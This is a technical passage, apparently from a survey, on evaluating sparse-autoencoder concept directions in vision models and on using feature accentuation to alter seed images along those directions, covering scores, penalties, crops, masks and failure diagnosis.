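Pach and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, measure whether the images that excite a direction resemble one another. A separate image encoder turns each of N images into a vector, and s_nm is the cosine between the vectors for images n and m. The direction's activations are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, giving a_n for image n. The score is then

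MS = (1 / N(N − 1)) Σ a_n a_m s_nm, summed over all pairs with n ≠ m

The score gives the most weight to pairs of images that both activate the direction strongly. Pach and colleagues asked 71 people which of two sets of images was more focused on one thing, using 1,000 questions that were each answered three times. The majority answer matched the score 79% of the time. Agreement was 56%, close to chance, when the two scores differed by less than 0.1, and 94% when they differed by more than 0.8.

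In CLIP, the best neuron in each layer scored 0.01. The best direction from one type of SAE scored between 0.57 and 0.73 when the SAE had as many directions as the layer had neurons, and 1.00 when it had 64 times as many. These are top scores, so they don't describe a typical direction, and the top score tends to be higher in a larger collection.

The score's formula also seems inconsistent with its reported values. Suppose a direction responds fully to 10 nearly identical images out of 1,000 and not at all to the rest. This direction is highly focused, but the formula gives it only 90/999,000, or about 0.0001, because it divides by the number of all pairs. Dividing by the total weight of the pairs would give about 1. Pach and colleagues describe the score as a weighted average, and their reported values of 1.00 make sense only if they divided by the total weight. Anyone using the score should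 check which version the code computes.

#### The Autointerpretability Score

The Autointerpretability Score (AIS) asks whether a description of a direction predicts where it will respond. Researchers first used it on language models, where the direction responds to words. Chiaburu and colleagues adapted it to images by having a model describe each part of the picture in words:

1. Find the ten images that excite the direction most, divide each into a 4 × 4 grid, and have a captioning model describe every square.
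2. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of these images, and ask it what the direction detects.
3. Give a language model this description and the captions, without activations, for the other five images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation in each square on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Correlate the predictions with the true activations.

A perfect description would score 1, and a useless one about 0. Because the second set of images is new, a vague or overly specific description should score low. As a control, Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions in one set-up, and the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01.

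Good reconstruction does not guarantee that an SAE's directions can be described. One study trained ReLU, TopK and matching-pursuit SAEs on patch vectors from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer, using bird photographs, 100 ImageNet classes and the object collection Caltech 101. Reconstruction R² was between 0.89 and 0.99 in all 27 combinations of SAE, model and dataset. However, the average AIS over about 200 directions ranged only from 0.15 to 0.35 for ReLU, 0.02 to 0.16 for TopK and 0.28 to 0.43 for matching pursuit.

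But some of these SAEs were hardly sparse. Each had 12,288 directions. For a typical patch, the ReLU versions used about half of them, which is many times the number of neurons in the layer, and the TopK versions used a fifth. The matching pursuit versions used at most 100 and had the best score in six of the nine pairings of encoder and dataset. The other two types may have scored low partly because they used so many directions.

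Chiaburu and colleagues also compared DINOv2's SAE directions with its neurons on the bird photographs. In the final layer, the directions had the higher AIS (0.35 against 0.28), but the neurons had the higher Monosemanticity Score (0.060 against 0.050). In the earlier layers, most neurons were excluded from the AIS calculation because their true and predicted activations were both zero, so those comparisons are weak.

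The metrics often disagreed in this way. Across the 27 combinations, only three pairs of metrics had a correlation stronger than 0.6, and only one of these correlations was in the expected direction, with sparser dictionaries staying closer to real activation vectors. Sparser dictionaries also had more coherence, although under the usual hypothesis sparse codes and nearly orthogonal directions should occur together. AIS and the Monosemanticity Score were not strongly correlated with each other or with any other metric.

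The formula may explain some of this. Chiaburu and colleagues print the Monosemanticity Score with the same division by all pairs, which would give low scores to directions that rarely respond, however focused they are. Consistent with this, their values run from 0.0004 to 0.106 and are lowest for the sparsest SAEs. The correlations also compare whole SAEs. They show that no single metric can pick the best SAE, but the metrics might agree better on the best directions within one.

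It is also uncertain how closely AIS reflects human judgement. Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 21 people and kept the answers of the 16 who gave usable descriptions. Participants studied one direction for branches and one for water, then marked where they expected each direction to respond in ten images. Six of the 20 images had to be excluded from the correlation because they contained no activation. On the other 14, the language model's scores correlated with people's at r = 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. The true agreement could therefore be weak or very strong, and a test of two easily named directions provides little evidence about directions that are hard to name.

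The captions are another source of error. They discard visual detail, and the resulting descriptions often used generic words. A fixed grid can also cut an object into pieces. Chiaburu and colleagues therefore caution that a low score may result from errors in the captioner or the language model. For example, one direction that Fel and colleagues found responds to the shadows of dogs, and captions that mention only the dogs would make it look uninterpretable. A high AIS is therefore stronger evidence that a direction is interpretable than a low AIS is that it isn't. Models that process the images directly would avoid the need for captions.

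#### Comparing directions with a category tree

Olson and colleagues avoid both captions and similarity scores by using WordNet, a database that arranges words into nested categories. They list the ImageNet classes that a direction responds to and find the smallest WordNet category that contains them all. The direction's coverage is

coverage = classes it responds to / ImageNet classes in that category

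A direction that responds to orcas and grey whales covers every class in the category "whale", so it scores 1. If it also responded to tractors, the smallest category containing all three classes would include a large part of ImageNet, and coverage would drop almost to zero. One odd class can therefore sharply lower the score of a mostly coherent direction. A direction for a single class also scores 1 automatically. Because of these problems, Olson and colleagues also report the average number of steps up the tree from the classes to their smallest common category.

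The 479 SAE directions in the previous section had coverage above 0.99. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 increased the count to only 593 and added no random directions or neurons, so the result doesn't depend on the exact threshold. Part of the gap may come from sparsity, since a neuron that is rarely zero will respond at least a little to most classes.

### When a concept is more than one direction

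All these checks assume that the concept is a direction. Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove in *Complete or Sparse* when this should hold for an ideally trained classifier. They assume that hidden variables generate the images and that the labels depend on some number of independent combinations of those variables. If the layer before the classifier has at least as many neurons as there are combinations, the best possible network represents the combinations linearly. With fewer neurons, the best representation is generally nonlinear. A classifier with 1,000 classes needs at most 999 neurons, so the 2,048 in ResNet50's second-to-last layer are enough, but 768 might not be.

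Recovering the individual variables also requires that each image involve at most k of them and that no combination of up to 2k cancel out in the layer. The limit is 2k because two images with k variables each can differ in as many as 2k, and if that difference cancelled out, both images would produce the same activations. These results make directions a sensible guess near the output, but they don't cover middle layers such as mixed4e.

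The choice of SAE adds assumptions about how concepts are arranged in activation space. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) derives these from the region where each code is active. For a ReLU SAE, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so the SAE suits concepts that such a boundary can separate from the rest. A TopK SAE suits concepts that can be separated by angle and that all need the same number of dimensions. In the paper's experiments, SAEs missed concepts that broke these assumptions. Retraining with a new random seed would not reveal the missed concepts, because every run has the same assumptions, but training a different type of SAE might.

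If a network represents one concept with weak activation along v and another with strong activation, no single boundary across v can isolate the weak one. Accentuation has the same difficulty. Because f_v(x) keeps growing with activation strength, gradient ascent would carry the image past the weak concept and show only the strong one.

Other concepts may form curves. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, represents days of the week, colours and temperatures along smooth curved shapes, or manifolds. An SAE could represent such a shape with a few directions that span it and are all active together, or with directions that each respond to one stretch of it. The five types of SAE they trained did something in between, spreading each shape over many partly redundant directions. When the concept was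 the year, many directions responded to the final digit, and so were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Because this evidence comes from a language model, it shows that SAEs can spread a concept this way, but not how often they do so in image classifiers.

Suppose an image network represented the angle of a turned head as a point on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and the dictionary contained the direction (1, 0), along which the score is cos θ. For a head at 60°, where the score is 0.5, accentuating this direction would turn the head towards 0° and then push the activity off the circle, since no point on the circle scores above 1. The viewer would see an exaggerated head at one angle and have no reason to suspect that the layer represents all the others. Starting from 180° would be worse, because a straight path along the direction passes through the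 centre of the circle, which doesn't correspond to any angle.

Directions on the circle can also look unstable even when two runs have found the same circle. One run might cover it with directions at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and another with directions at 45°, 135°, 225° and 315°. Each direction's best cosine with the other run's directions is then 0.71, which looks like a failure to replicate. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains some of the reported instability. Before an unstable direction is discarded, a useful check is therefore whether it belongs to a group whose members span the same subspace in both runs.

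Directions on the same curve need not be similar, so finding the group takes some care. On three known shapes in Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found that cosines between directions failed to group the right ones, but patterns of joint activity succeeded. They fitted an Ising model, borrowed from physics, which gives each pair of directions a coupling after accounting for the rest. Strong positive couplings suggest that directions jointly span a shape, and strong negative ones suggest that they each cover a different part of it. A simpler measure, how often one direction is active when the other is, separated the shapes about as clearly. If a direction has such partners, accentuating each of them from the same seed image would probably be more informative than any single picture, because the concept lies in how the pictures differ.

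## Turning a concept direction into a score to maximise

Gradient ascent maximises a single score that depends on the image, but a dictionary entry is a list of numbers. A researcher can compute several such scores from the same entry, and maximising the one that best measures a concept does not always add that concept to an image most cleanly.

Most of the candidates are weighted sums of the neurons, at least over part of their range:

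s(x) = h(x) · w

Here h(x) is the layer's activation vector, written f_l(x) earlier, and w is a list of weights. The gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇s = w₁∇h₁ + w₂∇h₂ + … + w_p∇h_p

where ∇h_i is the gradient of neuron i. The same weights therefore determine both what the score reads in an existing image and which neurons the ascent pushes up or down.

### An example with two neurons

In this made-up example, a layer has two neurons whose activations can be negative. It represents concepts a and b along the unit vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), respectively.

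Neuron 1 activates at 0.8 for either concept, so it is polysemantic. The dot product with a is 1 for a, but it is also 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28 for b, because the two directions are not at right angles. The weights (0.6, 0.8) give 0 for b. A readout is a set of weights chosen to measure one concept without responding to others.

| Score | Weights | Reading for a | Reading for b | Steepest ascent in the layer |
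|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.625a + 0.625b |
| Dot product with a | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.28 | a |
| Readout | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 | 1.04a − 0.29b |

Raising neuron 1 adds equal amounts of both concepts. The readout gives the cleanest measurement, but raising it both adds a and suppresses b. If a were a cat's face and b the front of a car, the picture might show a sharper cat and a fainter car. Raising the dot product adds only a.

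In a photograph that contains only b, maximising the dot product can still mostly strengthen b instead of adding a. Each unit of b raises the score by 0.28 and each unit of a raises it by 1, so this happens if a unit of b takes less than 28% of the pixel change that a unit of a takes. The readout avoids this problem because b has no effect on it.

The ascents in the table also change the layer's activity directly, whereas in practice the optimiser can only change pixels. Suppose the two neurons depend on different pixels, and the second is twice as sensitive as the first. A small step on the dot product then changes the activity in proportion to (0.8, 2.4), which is 2.5a − 1.5b. Even the dot product can therefore suppress b, so it is worth recording how the codes of similar directions change during the ascent.

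### Four scores from one dictionary entry

#### The dot product with the direction

The simplest score is h · d_j, where d_j is row j of the dictionary. This is the detector f_v from *Feature Accentuation*. The weights on h are d_j for every image, so the ascent can start from any image. The score also works with every kind of dictionary.

Its weakness is the leak. If the directions have length 1 and the activation vector is exactly z₁d₁ + … + z_m d_m, then

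h · d_j = z_j + Σ z_k (d_k · d_j), summed over all k ≠ j

The second term grows when the image contains concepts whose directions overlap with d_j. In the relaxed archetypal SAE described earlier, the two most similar directions had a cosine of 0.97, so their dot products would be almost interchangeable.

#### The encoder's value before the threshold

Before its threshold, an SAE's encoder computes

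u_j = h · e_j + t_j

where e_j is column j of the encoder matrix and t_j combines the learned offsets. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, treat these encoder weights as the feature's detector. The weights for the ascent are e_j, since the constant t_j has no gradient.

Training can shape e_j into a readout that cancels leaks from other concepts, but raising u_j may then suppress those concepts. Values below the threshold are also hard to interpret. In a ReLU SAE, u_j = −5 and u_j = −1 both give a code of zero and the same reconstruction. Nothing in the training requires an image with u_j = −1 to look more like the concept than one with u_j = −5, but gradient ascent on u_j still moves the image towards the higher value. In a TopK SAE, u_j can keep rising without the direction becoming active if the values for other directions rise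 faster.

#### The final sparse code

With ReLU, the final code z_j has the same gradient as u_j when u_j is positive, and a gradient of zero otherwise. With TopK, the gradient is nonzero only while u_j is among the k largest values. So gradient ascent on z_j can't start if the concept is inactive in the seed image.

Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) maximised this kind of score in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained a TopK SAE with codes shared by three vision models, then maximised the same code in each model. The resulting pictures showed concepts such as curves, animal haunches and the faces of crowds. These were separate feature visualizations for each model, not altered photographs.

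The missing gradient is partly an advantage when explaining a photograph, because a code of zero means the SAE has not detected the concept there, so there is nothing to accentuate. Switching to u_j would provide a gradient, but it might produce another case like the iguana that turned into a school bus. A researcher who wants to add an absent concept could start with u_j and switch to z_j once the code becomes active.

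The threshold removes small amounts of interference from the reading, but it doesn't help the ascent isolate the concept. Once the direction is active, the ascent again uses the weights e_j, including any that suppress other concepts.

#### A non-negative least-squares code

NMF has no encoder, so CRAFT finds a new image's codes by solving

z(x) = the z ≥ 0 that minimises ½‖h(x) − zD‖²

The target score is entry j of the solution. With CRAFT's 25 directions, the problem is small enough to solve again at every step.

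The gradient depends on which codes are positive. Let D_S contain only the directions with positive codes. As long as that set stays the same, the weights for each code are the corresponding column of

D_Sᵀ(D_S D_Sᵀ)⁻¹

The target's code normally has no gradient when it is zero, as with the final code of an SAE. Fel and colleagues obtain gradients by implicit differentiation, which uses the conditions the solution satisfies, without retracing the solver's steps. They use these gradients to draw a heatmap for each concept, not to synthesise images.

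When an image contains both concepts in the two-neuron example, the weights for a's code are (0.625, 0.83). These point the same way as the readout, so the ascent suppresses b. Once b's code reaches zero, the weights change to a itself. Maximising the fixed readout would instead keep pushing the layer towards a negative amount of b, which may not correspond to anything in an image.

Least squares works badly when two active directions nearly coincide. If their cosine is 0.97, the weights for one are about 16.9 times that direction minus 16.4 times the other. The ascent then mostly exaggerates the small difference between the two directions, and a slight error in either could change the picture considerably.

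A reasonable compromise is to maximise the dot product and check the result with the final code. If the dot product rises but the target direction's code stays flat and a similar direction's code rises, the picture probably shows the wrong concept.

### Where in the image to measure the score

With Q grid positions or patches, the score for position q and the spatial average are

s_q = h_q · w

s_avg = (h₁ · w + … + h_Q · w) / Q

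Scoring a single position works well for explaining a particular response, such as why a direction responded to an animal's ear. The human experiment in *Feature Accentuation* used this kind of target, a neuron's activation at the one position in mixed4e that matched the crop to be explained. The average over positions is better for questions about the whole image. But because it rises when the concept becomes stronger anywhere, the ascent may repeat the concept across the background even if the question is about one small object.

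Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation vector if the score is a weighted sum, but not if it is a thresholded code. Suppose an encoder takes a weighted sum, subtracts 1 and applies ReLU. If the weighted sum is 3 for one patch and 0 for the other 195, the average code is 2/196, or about 0.01. The weighted sum for the average vector is only 3/196, which is below the threshold, so its code and gradient are both zero.

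The score should therefore use the same kind of vector that the dictionary was trained on. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) trained SAEs on vectors from ten grid positions per image, so each code describes a single position. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025), which also synthesises images for SAE entries, used the spatially averaged output of ResNet-18, so its target is an average over positions.

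The score must also use the right neurons. InceptionV1 divides some layers into branches with different filter sizes, and two of Gorton's SAEs covered only one branch each. To use one of their directions in the whole layer, a researcher has to set its entries for the other branches to zero, which may leave out part of the feature. When Gorton later trained an SAE on all the branches of mixed3b, even the feature most concentrated in the original branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there.

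Gorton also found that InceptionV1 in Lucent, the software library that the accentuation code extends, differed slightly from the original in one normalisation layer. This significantly changed the model's behaviour, so a direction learned from one version may not mean the same thing in the other.

#### When the active patch is not the cause

In a transformer, each patch's activation vector also contains information from other patches, so the place where a direction is most active may not be where the concept appears. Han and colleagues found this in CLIP, where a direction they called "despair" was most active on a patch of background floor but depended on spilled pills and a frowning face elsewhere in the picture. They inspected the first 100 directions in each layer by hand and found few such cases before layer 9, but about 14% in layer 22.

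The floor patch can still be the target, because the gradient passes back through the network to the pills and the face, but the change is unlikely to appear at that patch. A mask based on where the direction is active would hide the important part of the picture. *Feature Accentuation* uses such a mask for neurons inside InceptionV1, where positions in a layer correspond more closely to places in the image.

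### Putting directions on the same scale

Accentuation maximises the target score minus λ times the distance from the seed image in an early layer. Doubling w doubles the score and its gradient but leaves the penalty unchanged, which has the same effect as halving λ. With the same λ, the penalty on a direction of length 10 is a tenth as strong, relative to the score, as on a direction of length 1. The longer direction's image may change more just because of that length, and a viewer could mistake the larger change for a clearer concept.

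*Feature Accentuation* reports that the useful range of λ depends on the model and layer but hardly on the image or feature. This finding comes from a test on InceptionV1 and VGG11, another convolutional network, in which 50 images were each accentuated towards the class with the second-highest score. Class scores within one network probably have similar scales, but scores along learned directions may not, since NMF and K-means can return directions of very different lengths.

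The first correction is to divide w by its length. SAE codes need a different correction if training didn't fix the lengths of the directions, because a code can then be large simply because its direction is short. Gorton multiplies each code by the length of its direction. This product is the length of the direction's contribution to the reconstructed activation vector, so it stays the same if the direction is shorter and the code is proportionally larger.

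Scores along directions of equal length can vary by different amounts across natural images. If the scores for one direction have a standard deviation of 5 and those for another 0.5, a rise of 1 is 0.2 standard deviations for the first and 2 for the second. Dividing each score by its standard deviation puts the rises in comparable units. It also makes the optimisation push harder on directions whose scores vary little, so the researcher should compare the pictures at a similar distance from the seed image or a similar standardised rise, not only at the same λ.

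Any scaling before the encoder belongs in the score too. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes subtracting the mean activation vector μ and then scaling each vector to length 1. If r = (h − μ)/‖h − μ‖, the weights for the ascent become

w = (e_j − (r · e_j)r) / ‖h − μ‖

The subtracted term removes any gain from just making h − μ longer. Otherwise, the ascent could raise the score by strengthening all the activity at once, without changing the concept's share of it.

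### Brain-guided accentuation

In the neuroscience study *Dissecting visual population codes with brain-guided feature accentuation*, Prince, Park and colleagues (2024) accentuated a learned weighting of many neurons. They used data from people who viewed photographs in an fMRI scanner, which measures activity in small volumes of brain tissue called voxels. They studied a region that responds to faces (FFA) and two that respond to scenes (PPA and RSC).

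They fitted linear regressions to predict two people's voxel responses from the 4,096 neurons in one layer of AlexNet. Each person's fit used 500 photographs, and the method allowed no negative weights and favoured zeros. They then averaged the weights over a region's voxels to get one list of 4,096 weights, which they call an encoding axis, and used it in place of v in the accentuation procedure.

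They first accentuated a photograph of several people in a room. Raising the FFA score exaggerated the faces and barely changed the background. Raising the PPA score emphasised walls and other straight-edged content, and it removed the people even though the target had no negative weights. An object's disappearance therefore doesn't prove that the target has a negative weight for it.

Prince and colleagues then used the first person's axes to accentuate 50 photographs, both upwards and downwards. The second person's regressions consistently predicted higher responses to the images accentuated upwards and lower responses to those accentuated downwards. The researchers call this result relatively unsurprising because the two people's axes are correlated, and they describe the work as a proof of concept. They had not yet shown the altered images to anyone in a scanner.

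In their last test, they tried to separate the two scene regions, whose axes had a correlation of 0.92 in one person and 0.82 in the other. The target was the PPA axis minus the RSC axis. On average, the predicted PPA response rose and the predicted RSC response fell, but the effect was small. If two axes of length 1 have a cosine of 0.92, their difference has a length of only 0.4, so an unchanged λ would restrain this target two and a half times as strongly as a target of length 1.

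This case shows that accentuating a combination of many neurons can produce changes that people recognise. The result may not hold for dictionary directions, because these weights were fitted by regression to predict brain responses, and the FFA axis may combine several of the network's own concepts.

#### Testing the predictions on real neurons

In a later experiment, *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded real responses from face-responsive areas in two macaques. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with a version trained to resist adversarial changes. Both models predicted the responses to natural photographs about equally well.

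They chose the five most reliable recording sites and ten seed images, and made 11 versions of each image designed to lower, maintain or raise the response. The next day, they showed these images to the monkey. The average correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.855 for the robust network and 0.470 for the standard one. In the second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. Wang (2025, *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium*) reports a similar advantage for adversarially trained networks in a larger comparison with five macaques and ten networks.

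*A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) traces such failures to a difference in how prediction and accentuation use the weights. Prediction depends on the dot product between the weights and natural image features, whereas accentuation moves an image's features in the direction of the weights. Natural images vary little in some features, particularly fine detail, so a regression can get the weights for those features badly wrong without losing much accuracy. Accentuation then follows the wrong weights and produces unnatural images.

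In the two-neuron example, suppose none of the photographs used for a regression contained b. Neuron 1's activation would then equal 0.8 times the strength of a in every photograph, so it would predict a perfectly. Raising that activation would still add as much b as a.

The encoder of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) also learns its weights from natural images, so it could have the same weakness even if its codes are accurate on ordinary photographs. Prince and colleagues want to examine how different feature sets, including SAEs, affect neural control.

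## Changing the seed image step by step

Once the target score is settled, the optimiser has to raise it without losing the photograph. *Feature Accentuation* combines the two aims in a single quantity for gradient ascent to maximise:

J(z) = average over τ of [ s(τ(x)) − λ‖f_early(τ(x)) − f_early(τ(x₀))‖ ], with x = F⁻¹(κz)

The seed image is x₀, and x is the current version of it. The optimiser adjusts z, a list of Fourier coefficients, rather than adjusting the pixels of x directly. Each coefficient describes the strength and position of one wave pattern running across the whole picture. F⁻¹ adds the patterns up into pixels, and κ is a fixed set of weights, larger for broad patterns than for fine ones.

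The random transformation τ crops the picture and adds a little noise. The first term in the brackets is the target score, in the simplest case the dot product with a concept direction. The second is the penalty, which compares the current picture with the seed image using all the activations of an early layer, at every position. The double bars stand for Euclidean distance.

Because this distance isn't squared, the penalty works roughly like a threshold. Suppose that, close to the seed image, the best change raises the score by G for each unit of distance in the early layer. Moving a small distance d then changes J by (G − λ)d. With G = 0.3 and λ = 0.5, every move lowers J, so the best image is the unchanged seed. With λ = 0.1, moving raises J until the gain per unit has fallen to 0.1. With a squared penalty, some movement would always raise J, since Gd − λd² is positive when d is small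 enough.

### One run from start to finish

1. Compute the Fourier coefficients of the photograph and divide them by κ, so that the first picture is the photograph itself.
2. Draw 16 random transformations. Apply each one to both the current picture and the seed image.
3. Run the results through the network. Record the target score for the current picture and the early-layer activations for both.
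4. Average J over the 16 transformations and compute its gradient with respect to z.
5. Update z with Adam, an optimiser that scales each step by the typical size of recent gradients.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for 100 steps, turn z back into pixels, and lay an opacity mask over the result.

Step 2 must apply the same transformation to both pictures. If one crop showed the iguana's head and the other its tail, the penalty would be large even if the picture had not changed.

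When Hamblin and colleagues used gradient ascent to optimise pixels directly on InceptionV1, the result tended towards adversarial noise, which changes the network's response without showing a person anything. The same procedure with Fourier coefficients made visible and meaningful changes. Adam's first step moves every coefficient by about the learning rate, however small its gradient, and κ then multiplies that step, so broad patterns change more than fine ones.

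The paper gives settings for two experiments, both on InceptionV1:

| Setting | Single neurons | Class scores |
|---|---|---|
| Seed images | 50, one for each neuron in mixed4e | 1,751 correctly classified photographs from 50 classes |
| Penalty layer | mixed3a | mixed3a |
| λ | 0.1 | 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 |
| Smallest crop (share of the image's width or height) | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Learning rate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
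| Steps | 100 | 100 |

The λ values in the two columns are not comparable, because a neuron's activation and a class score have different scales. The class-score experiment varied λ to see how it affected the network's processing of the pictures, so the values listed for it are not recommendations.

### Why the penalty uses an early layer

Related methods usually measure the distance from the seed image in pixels. When Hamblin and colleagues tried this, a faint pattern spread across the whole picture, most visibly in the background. They explain the pattern with three grey images: one plain dark, one plain light, and one striped in both shades.

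Suppose each image has 10,000 pixels, the dark shade is 0.50 and the light shade is 0.52. The pixel distance between the two plain images is √(10,000 × 0.02²) = 2. The striped image differs from each plain one in only half its pixels, so its distance from each is √(5,000 × 0.02²) = 1.41. By this measure, the striped image is closer to each plain image than they are to each other. To a person, the plain images look almost identical and the striped one looks different from both.

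An early layer contains edge detectors, which respond to differences between neighbouring pixels. In the simplest version, each detector subtracts a pixel from the one next to it. Every difference is 0 in both plain images, so the distance between them in this layer is 0. If the stripes are one pixel wide, every difference in the striped image has a size of 0.02, so its distance from each plain image is about 2. These distances match human vision, in which the two plain images look more like each other than like the striped one.

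A pixel penalty is small for faint texture, and since the network responds to faint texture, the optimiser adds it everywhere. An early-layer penalty is large for new edges but small for gradual changes in brightness. In maps of the difference between the seed image and the accentuated one, the background changes were patterned under the pixel penalty and smooth under the early-layer penalty, which fits this account.

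Penalties in late layers have the opposite weakness. These layers have discarded much of the detail, so two pictures that look quite different can have similar activations there. As a result, a penalty in one of InceptionV1's last layers allows hallucinations.

The evidence for preferring early layers is mostly visual. For each layer, Hamblin and colleagues made pictures at six values of λ from 0.05 to 10 and chose the most natural-looking one. The choice of layer made only a small difference to path similarity, their measure of how naturally the network processes the picture, though the earliest and latest layers scored slightly worse. A researcher can probably move the penalty a layer or two without much harm.

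### Finding a useful λ

When λ is very large, the picture is indistinguishable from the seed image, and when λ is very small, it looks the same as one made with no penalty. In a range between these extremes, each change of λ visibly changes the picture. *Feature Accentuation* describes a way to find this range without looking at any images.

The researcher runs the accentuation once at an extremely small λ and once at an extremely large one, such as 10⁻⁶ and 10⁶. After each run, the distance between the final picture and the seed image in the penalty layer gives an upper bound d_max and a lower bound d_min. For any other λ, the relative distance is

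D(λ) = (d(λ) − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)

A D near 0 means the penalty is barely letting the image change, and a D near 1 means it has no effect. If d_max is 50 and d_min is 2, a run that ends at a distance of 26 has D = 0.5, which is well inside the useful range. Since λ may have to change by several orders of magnitude, it makes sense to try powers of ten before narrowing the range.

The useful range of λ varies much more between models than between images, so Hamblin and colleagues conclude that a suitable λ often has to be found only once per model. In the threshold argument, the critical value of λ is G, the gain in score per unit of early-layer distance. G depends on how many activations the penalty layer has and how large they are, which may explain why the model matters so much.

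### Crops and noise

The procedure enlarges each crop to the full input size before passing it to the network. A crop one twentieth as wide as a 224-pixel picture is only about 11 pixels wide, so the network receives a few hairs or scales as if they were the entire image. The score and the penalty then apply to local detail, and the accentuated picture becomes crisper.

If all the crops are small, the optimiser can raise the score of each one by drawing a complete miniature of the feature in it, which leaves tiny hallucinations scattered over the full picture. Mixing crops of all sizes avoids this, because a miniature that raises the score of a small crop does little for the score of a large one. Hamblin and colleagues also place the crops uniformly over the picture, whereas an earlier method favoured the centre.

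For single neurons, they raised the minimum crop size to 0.6 and describe this as necessary. This was probably because the target in that experiment was a single grid position. A very small crop would put a different, greatly magnified part of the picture at that position, so the score would no longer measure what the experiment was meant to explain.

Noise is optional, but the class-score experiment added a small amount (a standard deviation of 0.02, with pixel values between 0 and 1). Noise tends to concentrate the changes in fewer areas, but too much makes the penalty dominate, and the picture stops changing.

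### Masking what the network did not respond to

The ascent changes whatever raises the score, including parts of the picture that contributed little to the original response. The mask hides those parts, using a heatmap of the seed image that can be made with any heatmap method. For class scores, Hamblin and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's activations by their influence on the class. For neurons inside the network, they used the neuron's own activation at each position.

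Most heatmaps are scaled so that the strongest region in each image has full colour. This discards the information the mask needs. In a photograph full of bananas, each banana looks unremarkable next to the others, while in a photograph without any, the most banana-like smudge lights up. Hamblin and colleagues therefore scale each value u against the heatmaps of a large set of natural images:

opacity(u) = 0 if u ≤ P₁
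opacity(u) = (u − P₁) / (P₂ − P₁) if P₁ < u < P₂
opacity(u) = 1 if u ≥ P₂

P₁ and P₂ are two percentiles of all the heatmap values in the set. With 1,000 images and a 7 × 7 heatmap for each, the percentiles come from 49,000 values. If the 90th percentile is 2 and the 99th is 6, a region with a value of 4 is half visible. If no region of a photograph exceeds 2, the mask hides the whole accentuated picture.

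The mask is meant to protect against cases like the iguana that turned into a school bus. No part of the iguana photograph should rank highly for "school bus" among natural images, so the mask should hide the bus however vivid it is. This protection depends on the quality of the heatmap and on the percentiles the researcher chooses. Lowering P₁ reveals weaker traces of the feature, but also more regions that merely happened to change.

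### Recognising a failed run

The picture may stay unchanged for several reasons. The penalty may be too strong, the noise may be too large, or the target may have no gradient, as when a sparse code is zero. The photograph may also show the feature so well that nothing is left to exaggerate. Hamblin and colleagues describe such an image as a local optimum. An image is a local optimum in this sense if no available change raises the score by more than λ per unit of distance, even if smaller gains are possible.

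The starting score helps to tell these cases apart. If it is among the highest for natural images, the feature is probably already fully present. If it is moderate, the researcher can repeat the run with λ close to zero and no noise. If the picture now changes, λ or the noise was too high, but if it still doesn't change, the likely cause is a missing gradient.

Hallucinations across the whole frame suggest that λ is too small or that the penalty is applied at too late a layer. Raising λ is easier to try. If the hallucinations persist as λ rises until the picture stops changing altogether, no value of λ will help and the penalty should move to an earlier layer. Miniature copies of a feature probably come from the crops, and a faint texture in the sky or on a plain wall probably comes from a pixel penalty or pixel optimisation.

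A learning rate that is too high produces a picture with little resemblance to the seed image, even at a sensible λ. *Feature Accentuation* illustrates this with the class "hummingbird". A rate that works for feature visualization from noise can move the image far from the seed photograph in the first few steps, and it never returns. Adam makes this worse because its first step is full-sized for every coefficient, and the penalty is exactly zero at the seed image, so it can't restrain that step. The problem is easy to spot in a plot of the early-layer distance during the run, which jumps at the start and stays high.

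The problem with the school bus is harder to notice because the optimisation works properly. The score rises, the picture looks natural and the change is easy to name. The warning signs are in the original photograph, where the score for the target is low and the heatmap has no region that stands out among natural images.

### Retuning for a concept direction

None of the published settings come from an experiment on learned directions, so they are best treated as starting points. The first setting to check is λ. Even after the directions are scaled to a common length, some may respond more readily than others to small changes in the early layer, so a researcher should measure D(λ) for a sample of directions before relying on a single value.

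The crops should suit the vectors the dictionary was learned from. CRAFT learns its directions from vectors computed on enlarged crops and averaged over all positions, so using a wide range of crop sizes during the ascent gives the network similar inputs. A direction scored at a single position probably needs the larger minimum crop size of 0.6, as the neurons did.

The penalty layer has to come before the target layer, with enough processing between them for the feature to change while the early activations stay close to those of the seed image. For a direction in mixed4e, a penalty in mixed3a is early enough. But mixed3b comes right after mixed3a, so for a direction in mixed3b the same penalty would restrain almost the same activity that the ascent is meant to raise. An earlier penalty layer would be the natural choice for that target, and Hamblin and colleagues note that the best penalty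 layer seems to depend on the target's layer.

Sparse codes also cause a problem for the mask. If a code is zero at 99.9% of positions, its 90th and 99th percentiles are both 0, so any positive value, however weak, makes its region fully visible. The researcher can compute the percentiles from positive values only, but this requires a much larger set of images, because 49,000 positions would contain only 49 such values. Dot products with the direction avoid this problem because they are rarely exactly zero, but they also pick up activity from overlapping directions.

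### Deeper networks and vision transformers

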